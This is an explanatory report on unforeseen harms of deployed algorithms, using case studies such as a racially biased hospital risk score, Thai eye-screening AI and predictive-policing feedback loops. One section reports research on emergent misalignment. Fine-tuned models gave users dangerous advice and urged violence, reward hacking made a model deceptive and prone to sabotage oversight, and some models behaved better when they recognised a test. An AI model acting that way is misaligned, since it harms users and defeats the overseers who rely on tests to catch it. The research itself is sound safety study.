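# Anticipating and guarding against unforeseen side effects of deployed algorithms

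## What an unforeseen side effect is

An unforeseen side effect of an algorithm is an effect of its use that its makers and operators neither intended nor expected. Hospitals, courts, lenders, employers and social platforms run algorithms that rank people or choose what people see, and the resulting harms are seldom deliberate. *Addressing the Unforeseen Harms of Technology* (Bliss, Butler and colleagues, 2024) assumes that most harms from technology come from a failure to recognise them before release. In its example, lenders understood how mortgage approval systems could raise profits, but not how they could make access to money more unequal.

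The many proposed safeguards range from exercises in imagining harm before release to monitoring afterward. A harm that nobody could have predicted calls for different precautions from one that a week of checking would have revealed, so the terms need careful definition.

### The parts of a deployed algorithm

The algorithms in this report are procedures, usually fitted to past data, that turn information about a case into a number or a choice. Developers start with data and an objective, the quantity the procedure should predict accurately or maximise. The data rarely include what developers care about, such as health or whether an applicant will be good at a job, so developers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that the algorithm predicts or optimises instead. A rule or a person then turns the algorithm's prediction into a decision.

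Deployment means using the algorithm on real people, data or systems, as opposed to training or testing it. From then on, its effects depend on the doctors or loan officers who act on its output, the people they treat or turn away, and the institutions whose past conduct produced the data.

A side effect is any effect of a deployed algorithm other than the one its operators deployed it to bring about. Some side effects are welcome, though the harmful ones get most of the attention. Programmers use the phrase in another sense. As Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, point out, in computer science a side effect is any change a program makes to the state of a system besides returning a value, and there is nothing bad about it. (Designers of artificial agents have a third use, in which a side effect is something a formal penalty can measure.)

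### A risk score for American patients

An unusually well-documented case comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial risk score that hospitals and insurers use to pick patients for high-risk care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

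Places are expensive, so a hospital would like to give them to the patients who would benefit most. Nobody can tell from a record who those patients are, because benefit depends on how each patient would fare with and without the help. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Need is also hard to measure, so the manufacturer used future cost as a proxy for need, which was already a proxy for benefit.

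The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and spending, to predict their total medical spending the next year. It did not use race. Patients scoring above the 97th percentile went automatically onto the list for enrolment. The hospital asked the doctors of other patients above the 55th percentile to consider enrolling them.

Obermeyer and colleagues had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They asked whether a given score meant the same thing for both groups. In symbols, where *R* is the score and *Y* is what later happened to the patient, an unbiased score satisfies

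E[*Y* | *R*, White] = E[*Y* | *R*, Black].

The equation roughly holds if *Y* is cost but fails badly if *Y* is health. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, they cost $35,541 and $34,059, respectively. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients at any given score.

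Both results can be true because Black patients generated $1,801 less in medical costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but insurance does not provide transport or time off work, and the researchers also cite evidence that Black patients trust doctors less and that doctors treat them unequally. A predictor that estimates cost accurately will therefore rank a Black patient below an equally sick White one.

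The study contains three answers to how much the proxy mattered, and people easily confuse them. The first comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally sick at the margin. The Black share of those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is an ideal, since the swaps rely on how sick patients turned out to be.

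The second answer comes from algorithms that could be built. The researchers trained three new predictors on the hospital's data, changing only the target. The table shows the make-up of the group at or above the 97th percentile for each predictor.

| Target of prediction | Share of all costs in the group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the group | Black patients in the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
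| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients but made the forecast of spending less accurate. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data on 3,695,943 patients. It counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions among Black patients than among White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

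Doctors could intervene between the score and the final decision, but they corrected little. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores, and the difference was not statistically significant in the researchers' test. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised that share to 26.9%.

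*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* classifies the case as "label bias", meaning that a biased proxy has replaced the ideal target.

### Merton's term and its later blurring

The sociologist Robert Merton named the general phenomenon in a 1936 article, "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action". Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) define Merton's term in *That's important, but* as the unforeseen outcomes of a person's action, desirable or undesirable. Merton counted as consequences only those parts of the later situation that would have been absent without the action.

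That test is harder to apply than it looks. Unequal access to American health care existed long before the risk score, so the score's own consequence is only the difference it made to who got help, and that difference depends on what the score is compared with. The rise from 17.7% to 46.5% compares it with a ranking based on patients' actual health. The rise from 14.1% to 26.7% compares two algorithms. Neither shows what would happen if hospitals chose patients without a score. The evidence is strong that the choice of proxy reduced the number of Black patients selected for help, but it leaves open whether they did worse than they would have done without any algorithm.

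Merton also listed reasons why people fail to anticipate consequences, and *Unintended by Design* (Parvin and Pollock, 2020) picks out three. The first is ignorance. The second is error, which includes assuming that what worked before will work in a new situation. The third is what Merton called "the imperious immediacy of interest", where people focus so much on the result they want that they don't consider other consequences. The last two are easy to see in the risk score, since predicting cost was standard practice across the industry and the programmes were partly meant to save money.

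Later writers mostly replaced "unanticipated" with "unintended" and treated the two as synonyms. Parvin and Pollock, drawing on the policy analyst Frank de Zwart, object that this hides effects that people expected but went ahead with anyway. In their example, a "smart cities" enthusiast describes a central traffic system that clears the road for ambulances. A colleague raises mass surveillance, hacking that could spread citywide, and the long wait once the ambulance reaches the hospital. The enthusiast replies that there are always unintended consequences. Since the colleague has just predicted these consequences, the enthusiast seems to be using the phrase to disclaim responsibility for them rather than to call them unforeseen.

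The conversation is a composite of the two writers' own encounters, and they give no figure for how often people use the phrase this way. However common the usage is, intention and anticipation are separate questions. An effect can be intended or not, and anticipated or not, which gives four combinations, illustrated here with the health-care case.

| | Anticipated | Not anticipated |
| --- | --- | --- |
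| **Intended** | The hospital wants very sick patients to reach the programme and expects the score to find them. | Empty: nobody can aim at a result without having it in mind. |
| **Not intended** | The hospital knows that any cut-off will leave some sick patients just below it, and accepts this. | Black patients rank below White patients who are equally sick. |

An unintended effect is one that nobody aimed at, whether or not somebody expected it. An unanticipated or unforeseen effect is one that the people responsible did not expect. Do and colleagues make the same distinction, treating every unanticipated consequence as unintended but only some unintended ones as unanticipated. They study unintended consequences, the larger class.

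Putting the racial gap in the bottom right-hand cell requires some inference. Obermeyer and colleagues had no contact with the manufacturer until they finished their analysis, so they had no direct evidence of what its staff expected when choosing cost as the target. They concluded that the bias was inadvertent. The manufacturer's willingness to repeat the analysis and work on a fix is consistent with this conclusion but doesn't prove it.

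### Unforeseeable, and unforeseen by whom

"Unforeseeable" does not belong in the table. Whether a developer expected an effect is a fact about that developer. Whether the developer could have expected it, with reasonable effort and the knowledge then available, depends partly on how much effort it is reasonable to demand, and that is a normative question. Bliss and colleagues argue that many harms were "willfully unforeseen": a proper analysis would have found them, and nobody did one, because companies reward staff for shipping code and universities reward them for publishing. (Whether surprise ever excuses anyone is a further question. Bliss and colleagues think that it does not when the harm was foreseeable.)

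The manufacturer had some excuse for not foreseeing the racial gap. The Society of Actuaries had judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. The score left race out, and it passed the obvious test by predicting cost about equally accurately for Black and White patients. The research was also less clear than it seems in hindsight. Obermeyer and colleagues say that researchers had known of the spending gap for at least two decades, citing *Black-White Differences in the Use of Medical Care by the Elderly* (Escarce and Puffer, 1997). But *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Public and Private Medical Care Expenditures* (Escarce and Kapur, 2003) found that White, Black and Hispanic seniors in similar health had similar total spending. Those seniors were on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, while the hospital's patients were 51 on average and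 mostly had commercial insurance. Even so, a conscientious reader in, say, 2010 could have been unsure whether the gap existed.

The gap was unforeseen, but on this evidence it was foreseeable. Finding it did not require the literature, only a comparison of scores with diagnoses, separately by race. The manufacturer made this comparison on millions of its own patients after outsiders raised the matter. The check may not need much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a tool that identified the distorted cost target from 1,024 patient records, although its developers already knew the distortion was there.

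Bliss and colleagues note that affected communities often easily see harms that the people building a technology miss. In the health-care case, the knowledge needed to foresee the harm was split between patients and the manufacturer. Patients who couldn't get to appointments, or who distrusted their doctors, knew why a sick person might run up small bills, but few of them can have known that a hospital was ranking them by their predicted bills. The manufacturer knew about the ranking but, as far as anyone can tell, had not considered why a sick person's bills might be small. Asking patients whether the score could harm them would have achieved little unless somebody also told them what it predicted.

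So "unforeseen" is shorthand. In full, an effect is unforeseen *by* someone, *at* some time and *under* some description.

### Three hard cases

Suppose the makers of a risk score keep a risk register, a list of what might go wrong with the project. One entry reads "may understate the needs of patients with poor access to care". Nobody follows it up, the product ships, and the harm occurs. The team did not intend this harm, but it did foresee it, even if it thought the harm unlikely. If foreseeing a harm required thinking it more likely than not, a firm could write down a one-in-ten chance of disaster and then truthfully call the disaster unforeseen. A harm should count as foreseen if the team took the possibility seriously and described it in enough detail for someone to check. An entry that reads "possible bias" is too vague to count, because otherwise a firm could claim to have foreseen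 any harm by listing enough vague worries.

Suppose the engineers who clean the claims data notice that patients from some districts have severe diagnoses and hardly any bills, but the team that sets the cut-off never hears of it. Only the engineers anticipated the problem. Whether the firm did too is debatable, because it depends on whether a firm knows what its members know. There is little need to settle that, since the harm was foreseeable for the firm on almost any standard of effort: it could have found out by asking its own staff.

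*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) discusses a similar real case, the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 while the operator was looking at a phone. US crash investigators found that Uber's managers could review operators' behavior on the road but rarely did. In the smart-city conversation, the gap is between institutions, and the enthusiast explains that a different entity with a different budget is responsible for hospital waiting times.

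In the third case, people expect the type of harm but not its size. A well-read analyst might have guessed that a cost-based score would disadvantage Black patients slightly, and still have been astonished that their share was more than two and a half times as high in an unbiased simulation. Whether the effect was anticipated depends on whether it is described as "some racial gap" or "a gap this large". A sensible rule is to count it as unforeseen if knowing its true size would have changed the decision to deploy, even if people expected that type of harm.

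A side effect that is larger than expected can reverse the overall effect. Bliss and colleagues mention self-driving cars, which are likely to be more efficient per mile but may lead people to travel more miles. A planner who expects only a little extra driving will forecast a fall in emissions, but enough extra driving would make emissions rise.

### Malfunction, misuse and externalities

Side effects are easy to confuse with malfunctions. In Floridi and colleagues' terms, an artefact dysfunctions when it fails to do what it is supposed to do, and misfunctions when it may do its job but also produces unintended and undesirable effects. UnitedHealth Group, whose product Impact Pro was at issue in the study, said in a statement quoted in the *Star Tribune*'s "Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm" that researchers had validated its cost model as "highly predictive of cost,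 which is what it was designed to do". The numbers support that claim, so if the score's job was to predict cost, it misfunctioned rather than dysfunctioned.

Obermeyer and colleagues describe the stated goal as predicting complex health needs, and by that standard the score partly failed. The company's defence works only if the task was just to predict costs. Floridi and colleagues trace malfunction to gaps between the function a designer intends and the purpose a user perceives. Their account fits a hospital that wanted to find people in need but received a prediction of what their care would cost.

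They go further and argue that software, considered as a design rather than as a copy running on a machine, cannot dysfunction at all, because every apparent failure is really an error in the design. De Haas and Houkes (2025) dispute this in *Can't Software Malfunction?*. In their reconstruction, the argument assumes, among other things, that software's creators have "complete control", and it would give software engineers wider responsibilities than the makers of other artefacts have. The dispute has limited bearing on side effects, because a program can do harm while running exactly as written, and a search for bugs will not find the cause.

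Misuse differs from an unforeseen side effect because someone intends the harm. Do and colleagues mention AI research that made deepfakes possible and so helped disinformation spread. The researchers did not intend the disinformation, and perhaps did not expect it, but the people who made the fakes intended and expected it. To a developer, misuse can look like another unforeseen effect. The practical difference is that a person who wants the harm will look for ways around a safeguard, which nobody was doing in the case of Black patients' low medical bills.

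That leaves the harms that a firm knowingly imposes on other people. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and pollution is the usual example. An influential 2016 paper on AI safety by Dario Amodei and colleagues defined an accident as a case where a designer had an objective in mind but the system produced "harmful and unexpected results". Raji and Dobbe object that this definition assumes the designer meant well. Sometimes the deployer knowingly benefits from the very thing that harms someone else. They point to the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations, which led subscribers to sue over the exposure of their private records. Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have been as willing to compromise without a legal duty to protect those records. They would also widen "side effects" to include the harms of building a system, such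 as badly paid data labelling and the energy used in training. Those harms are real, but they come from production, so an algorithm that was never deployed would cause them too.

An externality that a firm knowingly imposes is an anticipated effect, even if the firm regrets it. An unforeseen effect can also become an anticipated one without any change in the algorithm. The racial gap in the risk score was, as far as the evidence goes, unforeseen until someone ran the comparison. Once the manufacturer had confirmed the gap, anyone who kept selling or using the score unchanged would have been imposing a known harm. On 25 October 2019, the day the study appeared in print, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive and called on the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. They did not ask what anyone had foreseen. Their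 letter described the results as unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not", according to *Fox 5 NY's NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*.

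## What testing before release cannot show

The manufacturer of the hospital risk score could have found the racial gap before release with one comparison. Developers who test carefully still miss other side effects. To test a predictive algorithm, developers usually set aside part of their data at random (the held-out data), train the algorithm on the rest, and count its errors on the held-out data. To test a chatbot, they write a list of prompts and grade the answers. Either way, they try the system on a limited number of cases they chose and look for outcomes they decided to count. Testing can miss harm for several reasons, and more testing helps with some of them much more than with others.

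### Harms too rare to turn up

Suppose a developer runs a system *n* times and sees no harm. Let *p* be the probability that a single use causes harm, and suppose the trials are independent, so that the result of one gives no information about the next. The probability of *n* clean trials is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. A clean run is weak evidence against any value of *p* that would often produce one, and statisticians conventionally draw the line at 5%. The highest rate of harm that the run fails to rule out satisfies

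(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommended that surgeons reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations use it for any series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can be 95% confident only that the death rate is below about 3%.

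After 10,000 tests without a failure, a system's rate of harm could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If people use the system 100 million times a day, that is up to 30,000 harms a day. This is an upper bound, and the true rate may be zero. But a system that does harm once in 10,000 uses has a 37% chance of passing all 10,000 tests, and at that level of use it would cause about 10,000 harms a day.

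More testing lowers the bound, but only in proportion to the number of trials. Lowering it to one harm a day would take 300 million tests without a harm, equivalent to three full days of real use. Developers can find rare harms faster by concentrating on cases they suspect are dangerous, but only if they suspect the right ones. The failure rate on these hand-picked cases also doesn't estimate the failure rate in ordinary use.

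The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the situations in which people will use the system. If a developer makes 10,000 tests by rewording 100 prompts, they may provide little more evidence than 100 independent tests, in which case the bound is nearer 3% than 0.03%. Realistic trials are often harder to arrange than independent ones.

### When the clinic differs from the test set

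Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was built and tested on and the data it receives in use. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) mentions a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor. The problem emerged only after the product went on sale in Asia. Presumably nobody had tested it in a home where people sleep on the floor.

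A field study in Thailand shows in more detail how a shift does harm. Diabetic retinopathy is an eye disease that can cause blindness if doctors don't catch it early. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients and 200 retinal specialists, and its health ministry wanted to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere for review, a process that could take up to ten weeks. A deep-learning system from Google Health identified signs of the disease with more than 90% accuracy and could in principle return a result in under ten minutes, according to the *MIT Technology Review* article *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*.

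*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes what happened when nurses in eleven Thai clinics used the system. The researchers visited regularly over eight months, watched the screenings and interviewed the nurses (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

Google had trained the system on high-quality scans and designed it to reject any photograph below a set standard. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Under the original protocol, a patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Some nurses thought the rejected images showed no disease and the extra appointments were pointless. The system also had to upload each image, and several clinics had slow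 internet connections. One nurse complained of screening only ten patients in the first two hours, though people had been waiting since six in the morning.

The rejections were a precaution, since a diagnosis from a blurred photograph could be wrong. But combined with poor lighting and a strict referral rule, they caused patients to travel, miss work and worry. The team changed the referral rule so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected images together with the patient's records before anyone had to travel.

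The system's ability to recognise the disease seems to have held up. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a later trial in Thailand's national screening programme, in which 79.2% of the system's positive results were correct, compared with 75.6% for retina specialists. For negative results, the figures were 95.5% and 92.4%. Poor images are a wider problem, though. According to MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images*, researchers at Temple University in Philadelphia found that photographs from nine primary-care sites were three times as likely to be unusable as those from two eye clinics.

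A few days of testing in one of the Thai clinics would probably have revealed the trouble there, whereas testing on more photographs of the original kind would not. Accuracy measured only on gradable images cannot show how many images will be ungradable. Testing in the place of use is therefore worth much more than a larger test set, but it has to be repeated wherever conditions differ. Conditions also change after release, sometimes because the algorithm changes the data, and a guarantee of robustness covers only the range of changes someone has specified.

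### Equal scores from different models

A good score, even on a trustworthy test set, may leave much of a model's behaviour undetermined. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. The developer gets one of them, more or less by chance.

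Their simplest experiment used ResNet-50, a standard program for recognising objects in photographs. Training starts from random numbers set by an arbitrary "seed". The researchers trained 50 copies that differed only in this seed, and tested them on ordinary photographs, on heavily distorted versions of the same photographs, and on ObjectNet, a collection of familiar objects in unusual settings. They did the same with 30 copies of BiT, a larger and more accurate model, varying only the random start of its final stage of training. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

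| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The drop in average accuracy from the first row to the others reflects ordinary distribution shift, while the increase in the numbers in brackets reflects underspecification. The ResNet-50 copies scored almost the same on ordinary photographs. On pixelated ones, a copy two standard deviations above the average would score about 24.5%, and a copy two standard deviations below it about 14.9%. A developer could not have used scores on ordinary photographs to pick the better copy, because their correlation with scores on distorted photographs was indistinguishable from zero.

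Other failures come from misleading patterns in the training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink did predict cancer in the training pictures, so any model that made the best use of those pictures would learn to look for it. With underspecification, by contrast, one of the candidate models may be good, but the held-out test can't show the developer which one.

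The same thing happened, to a lesser degree, with medical models. The accuracy of ten copies of a retinal-disease model varied more on images from a type of camera not used in training than on the standard test (one-sided p = 0.007). Ten copies of a skin-condition model varied more than chance would explain for patients of one skin type (p = 0.03), but the apparent variation for another type was consistent with chance. D'Amour and colleagues treat the skin results as exploratory.

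In a more striking experiment, they trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. Every version's judgements correlated with human judgements at between 0.87 and 0.90. But the correlation between how strongly a version associated an occupation with women and the actual share of women in that occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. These experiments all used stress tests, so they show that the versions differ but not how much harm the differences would do in use.

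More held-out data is nearly useless here because the copies already score equally on it. Stress tests do show differences between the copies, provided that the developer tests the exact copy that will be released and tests again after retraining. But somebody has to think of each stress to test. A partial way around this is to train several copies and look for inputs on which their outputs differ. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies gave different answers for 50.9% of ObjectNet images, compared with 24.5% of ordinary images of the same kinds of object. This method doesn't require knowing the right answers, but it won't reveal a mistake that all the copies share.

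### Outcomes nobody measured

A test gives results only for the outcomes that somebody chose to measure. If testers record no harm in 10,000 trials, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the rate only for the kinds of harm they would have recorded.

The headline figure in the Thai clinics was the share of correct diagnoses, which does not account for a day's lost wages. The Google system had a CE mark, the European approval, which also covered Thailand. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reports that in 2020 the standards for that mark and for clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration likewise dealt primarily with accuracy and did not explicitly require an AI tool to improve outcomes for patients.

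Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a self-driving car whose makers carefully test that it obeys traffic rules and yields to pedestrians. It may still drive fast through a puddle and soak people on the pavement. They point out that side effects are typically hard to identify at the design stage, though those that stop the machine from finishing its task are relatively easy to identify. Developers nearly always measure whether the task gets done, so they will notice anything that interferes with it. A car that splashes people still reaches its destination, just as the hospital risk score predicted costs accurately while ranking sick Black patients too low.

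Tests before release sometimes leave out the user. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that chatbots identified medical problems with 95% accuracy in the lab, but when volunteers asked them for help, the results were worse than those of a Google search because of how the volunteers wrote their prompts. The lab figure did not measure whether a worried person, typing whatever seems relevant, ends up doing the right thing, which is what matters to a patient.

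Repeating a test that doesn't measure an outcome will never reveal that outcome, however large *n* becomes. Adding a measurement would reveal it, but someone has to think of the outcome first. Open-ended observation partly avoids this requirement, since the nurses in Thailand could complain about anything, including the internet connection. But observation can also miss patterns across patients. A doctor who sees patients one at a time would have little chance of noticing that a risk score ranks one group below another.

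### Fine-tuning that changes unrelated behaviour

Language models add a further difficulty, because training one to do a particular task can change how it behaves on others. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a relatively small set of examples, usually to improve it at some job. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and advocated the eradication of humanity. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published a version of the work in January 2026. According to *Emergent Misalignment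 Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), the team found the effect by accident.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) tested whether insecure code in particular causes broad misalignment or whether any fine-tuning would. The team, at OpenAI, generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested the copies on 44 unrelated prompts. Wrong answers in any of the fields produced broad misalignment, and correct answers did not. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Mild misalignment appeared even when the training set was only partly bad, with a quarter of the health answers wrong or three quarters of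 the code insecure.

How strong the effect is depends heavily on the model. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models with publicly available weights on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, leaving out test items from the same field as the training data. If *r* is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and *r*′ the rate afterwards, their score is

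Δ = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*),

the share of the remaining room for deterioration that the model used up. The average score was 0.565 for the worst model, Ministral-3-14B, and 0.001 for the best, Qwen3.8-27B, with the other six between 0.079 and 0.306. Control models, trained on the same prompts with good answers, scored close to zero.

The results for Ministral and Qwen, the two extremes, are hard to interpret. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may be due to reduced ability. The fine-tuning method left much of Qwen's unusual architecture untouched, which may be why the model barely changed. Each combination also had only one training run.

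Researchers still disagree about the cause. Wang and colleagues split GPT-4o's internal activity into components and found one that was most active on text by morally dubious characters and became more active after the bad fine-tuning. Strengthening this component in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed them. Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, including some villains. Bad advice is what a villain would give, so fine-tuning on it strengthens the model's tendency to imitate villains in other ways too.

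Li and colleagues think this "persona" account makes the effect look more general than it is. They measured how close 822 test prompts were to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation. The closer a prompt was, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73. When they changed the format of the training examples from advice to code, or the reverse, but kept the content the same, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. Models that had only been told to act evil showed no such link between distance and malice.

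That is good evidence against a switch that turns the whole model evil, but weaker evidence against the persona account itself, because Wang and colleagues changed the behaviour by intervening on the component, and they too found that different datasets activated different components. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from interventions on four other models.

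Vetter and colleagues also traced these components to web pages about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on the pages themselves did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers with the same content did. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that human writing can cause it too. Fine-tuning on even the most upvoted answers to chemistry questions from an online forum produced some broad misalignment, though less than fine-tuning on the most downvoted ones. This is hard to reconcile with the clean controls at OpenAI. The question-and-answer format may matter as much as who wrote the text, which would fit the results of Li and colleagues, but nobody seems to have tested all of this together.

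The remedy is uncertain as well. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated GPT-4o's misalignment with about 120 examples of secure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) saw an even faster recovery in a smaller model they had trained on risky financial advice. But their good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared once they equalised the lengths. They did not repeat the GPT-4o experiment, so its result may stand, but developers have reason to check for the same flaw.

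Reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training by exploiting flaws in the grading, is a more realistic cause of emergent misalignment than deliberately bad training data. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an independent replication of emergent misalignment from reward hacking. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems, it scored 0% on their main misalignment test but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

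More testing helps with emergent misalignment if it covers behaviour far from the training task. Developers had little reason to run such tests before 2025 but have good reason now. Adding more questions of the usual kind is less useful. Across the eight models that Domingues and colleagues studied, fine-tuning on insecure code gave an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight questions most researchers use, but it raised the average discrimination score by 0.18. Domingues and colleagues also cite evidence that some remedies only hide the problem, so that a model passes the standard tests but misbehaves when a particular context triggers it. Looking inside the model may give earlier warning. In OpenAI's experiments, the villainous component became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, before any misbehaviour appeared in the answers.

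Evidence from 2025 and 2026 also indicates that some language models behave differently, often better, when they interpret a situation as a test. Adding more tests that a model can recognise will not fix this, but tests that closely imitate ordinary use may help.

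## Effects that arise only through use

Some side effects appear only once people or other programs respond to an algorithm, so testing the algorithm alone cannot reveal them. By contrast, a tester can find out in a laboratory that a chatbot gives dangerous advice by asking it the right question. In *Responsible innovation, anticipation and responsiveness*, Steen, Timan and van de Poel (2021) examine decision aids for Dutch police and fine collectors, and warn that effects that arise through use can occur even when the designers mean well and work carefully.

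### Patrols that find crime where they are sent

In a feedback loop, an algorithm's outputs change the data from which it later learns or is judged. For example, predictive policing software uses records of past crime to decide where officers should patrol. The officers record the crimes they come across, which can only be in the places they patrol, and those records go back into the software.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models predictive policing with one officer and two districts, A and B. Each day the officer goes to one district, chosen at random with a probability equal to its share of all recorded crimes. The officer finds a crime there with a probability equal to the district's true crime rate, which is fixed, and each crime found adds one record. The goal is for a district with 60% of the crime to get 60% of the patrols.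 The model assumes that officers have no prejudice about what they record, which is generous to the police.

Suppose the two districts have the same crime rate, but A starts with 60 records and B with 40. Of the next 100 patrols, about 60 go to A and 40 to B. If half of all patrols find a crime, that adds 30 records in A and 20 in B. The totals are now 90 and 60, so A still has 60% of the records, and the new data seem to confirm that it has more crime. In any actual run, chance moves A's share up or down, and early shifts tend to persist. Ensign and colleagues show that the long-run share is a random draw from a distribution that depends only on the starting counts. If each district starts with one record, every share between 0 and 100% is equally likely.

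Now suppose the records for A and B both start at 50, but patrols find a crime 60% of the time in A and 40% of the time in B, so the correct share for A is 60%. The table shows the average outcome when the software updates after every 100 patrols.

| Round | Patrols in A | Crimes found in A | Crimes found in B | A's share of all records afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 20.0 | 53.3% |
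| 2 | 53.3 | 32.0 | 18.7 | 55.8% |
| 3 | 55.8 | 33.5 | 17.7 | 57.8% |
| 4 | 57.8 | 34.7 | 16.9 | 59.4% |
| 5 | 59.4 | 35.6 | 16.2 | 60.7% |

In the fifth round the share passes the correct value and keeps rising. It reaches 75% after a little over thirty rounds and 90% after about 700, and in the limit A gets every patrol. Ensign and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the two rates differ, even if they are 10% and 11%. The proof doesn't cover how long this takes, and when the rates are that close, the drift is extremely slow. If each district started with 50 records, the worse one would have only about 56% of the records by the time the other had 500. Software that trains only on recent records drifts faster, because each new find counts for more.

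Their correction is to discard each crime found in a district with a probability equal to that district's share of patrols. If 90% of patrols go to A and 10% to B, the discard probabilities are 90% in A and 10% in B. In the example, 90 patrols in A find 54 crimes, of which 5.4 are kept on average, and 10 patrols in B find 4, of which 3.6 are kept. This gives the correct ratio of 60 to 40, as would any other split that sends some patrols to both districts. A police department could do this without access to the software's inner workings, since the correction only filters the input.

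Ensign and colleagues also ran simulations based on Oakland, California, starting from 609 and 379 recorded incidents in two districts. Estimates of drug use implied that the first should get 56.7% of the patrols. Without the correction, their model eventually sent it every patrol. Crimes that residents report don't depend on where officers are, so including them reduces the error. With half the weight on reported crimes, the researchers' formula gives the first district about 60%, which is still too high but much closer to the estimate. With the correction, the share settled near the right value.

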